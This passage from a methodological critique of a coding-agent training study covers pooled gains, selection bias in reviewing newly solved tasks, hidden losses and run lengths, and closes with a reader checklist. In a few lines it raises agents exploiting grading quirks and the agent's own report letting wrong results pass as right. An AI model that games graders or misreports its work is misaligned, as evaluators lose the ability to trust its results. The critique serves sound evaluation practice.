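Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that the agent had not seen in training. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same company, explains why this matters. Held-out tasks from the training environment share its tool formats and grading quirks, so an agent that exploits these can pass the tasks without having learned a transferable skill.

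The pooled gain across the benchmarks is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, when the two closely related versions of Terminal-Bench are counted once. But each in-house score comes from one run per task, and all of them depend on one trained agent. The two DeepSWE baselines differ by five tasks even though they use the same untrained model and harness.

The only control is the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the expert-written tasks and the special reward mattered, or whether the same amount of training on ordinary coding tasks would have worked as well.

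### What reading the newly solved tasks can show

To find out what the agent had learned, Mehta and colleagues compared its trajectories from before and after training, concentrating on tasks that went from failure to success. On one task with 20 requirements, the old agent built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, failing 16 of 137 tests. The new agent passed all 137. The paper describes four habits that training seems to have corrected: dropping requirements, testing too narrowly, breaking existing behaviour and trusting unchecked assumptions.

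These examples are useful for generating hypotheses, but selecting tasks this way guarantees that the new agent will look better. The rerun of the airline's old agent showed that some tasks go from failure to success without training. In each of those tasks, a reader will probably find a mistake in the first trajectory that the second avoids. A reader who looked only at tasks that went from success to failure would conclude that the agent had become more error-prone.

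The paper doesn't report how many tasks the new agent lost. Its net gain of 35 on SWE-bench Pro could mean 35 fixes and no breaks, or 135 fixes and 100 breaks. Losses were probably substantial in an earlier study by the same group, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 77 SWE-bench Pro tasks that another model newly solved, but that model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, a net gain of about 42 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the model lost about 35 tasks it had previously solved.

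Ritchie and colleagues state that their selected cases don't show how common each behaviour is, and they add measurements from all 731 pairs of runs. For example, the share of runs with a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The coding study's existing trajectories could be used to make the same measurements.

It does analyse all 83 of the old agent's failures on DeepSWE. The median failed run passed 86% of the requested tests, and 84% of failed runs left existing behaviour intact, so about 13 broke something. It gives no matching figures for the new agent's 64 failures. If 20 of those broke existing behaviour, the new agent would be solving more tasks than the old one but also breaking existing behaviour more often. The stored test results would show whether this happened.

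The shorter runs are also hard to interpret. The median length fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. These medians include failed runs, and nearly all the Terminal-Bench 3 runs failed. The new agent may work more efficiently, or it may stop sooner on tasks it can't solve. Mehta and colleagues don't report token use, so each step might also involve more reasoning.

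At most, the study shows that the trained agent solves more coding tasks than the model it started from, including tasks published after its training data was collected. The study's explanations for the improvement are plausible but unproven, and it can't show whether the remaining failures became more or less serious.

| Explanation still open | Cheapest extra analysis | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
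| The net gain hides many losses | Publish fixes and breaks for each benchmark with paired runs | Stored results |
| The new habits appear only in selected successes | Blindly grade a random sample of pairs, including losses and repeated failures | Stored trajectories |
| Remaining failures do more damage | Count broken tests of existing behaviour before and after | Stored test results |
| Runs are shorter because the agent gives up | Compare steps separately for tasks both agents solved and tasks both failed | Stored trajectories |
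| The agent reasons more in each step | Count tokens | Stored trajectories, if complete |
| Defective tests account for the SWE-bench Pro gain | Rescore the 251 tasks that Dan and colleagues neither repaired nor retired | Stored results |
| The test runs were lucky | Repeat both agents on the smaller benchmarks | New runs |
| Any similar coding practice would have worked | Train a control on ordinary tasks with the same budget | New training |

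### A checklist for readers

Missing evidence doesn't make a claim false, but it leaves a particular alternative open.

| Question | Evidence to look for | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Agent, tasks, faults, main outcome and margins, with a date before the results | The researchers may have chosen the most favourable measure afterwards |
| What did the new agent have to beat? | A control with the same training or extra turns, minus the ingredient under test | Practice or another attempt may explain the gain |
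| Were the test tasks and faults new? | Lists of both for training and testing, with separate results for new ones | The agent may handle only what it practised |
| Did the faults take effect? | Planned and triggered runs in each arm | The new agent may have met fewer faults |
| Did the agents have equal resources? | Limits and actual use of calls, tokens and retries | The new agent may simply have tried more |
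| Could an agent have known the answers? | Fresh or altered tasks and a restricted network | Memory or leaked answers may explain successes |
| What did each run leave behind? | A check that ignores the agent's own report, and a count of silent failures | Wrong results may have passed as right |
| Was the grading fair to both agents? | Blind grading, with the judge's error rates for each arm | Confident or longer writing may have won better grades |
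| Does the agent succeed every time? | Several runs per task, and the number of tasks it never solves | Some occasional failures may have become permanent |
| Could the gain be chance? | Intervals based on tasks, and several training seeds for a claim about a method | The tasks, runs or trained agent may have been lucky |
| Where did the failures go? | Each task's outcome before and after, including severity | Honest failures may have become silent or harmful |
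| What happens without faults? | Clean and faulted success rates side by side | Ordinary work may have got worse |
| Which trajectories did the researchers read? | A random sample that includes tasks the new agent lost | The explanation may fit only the successes |
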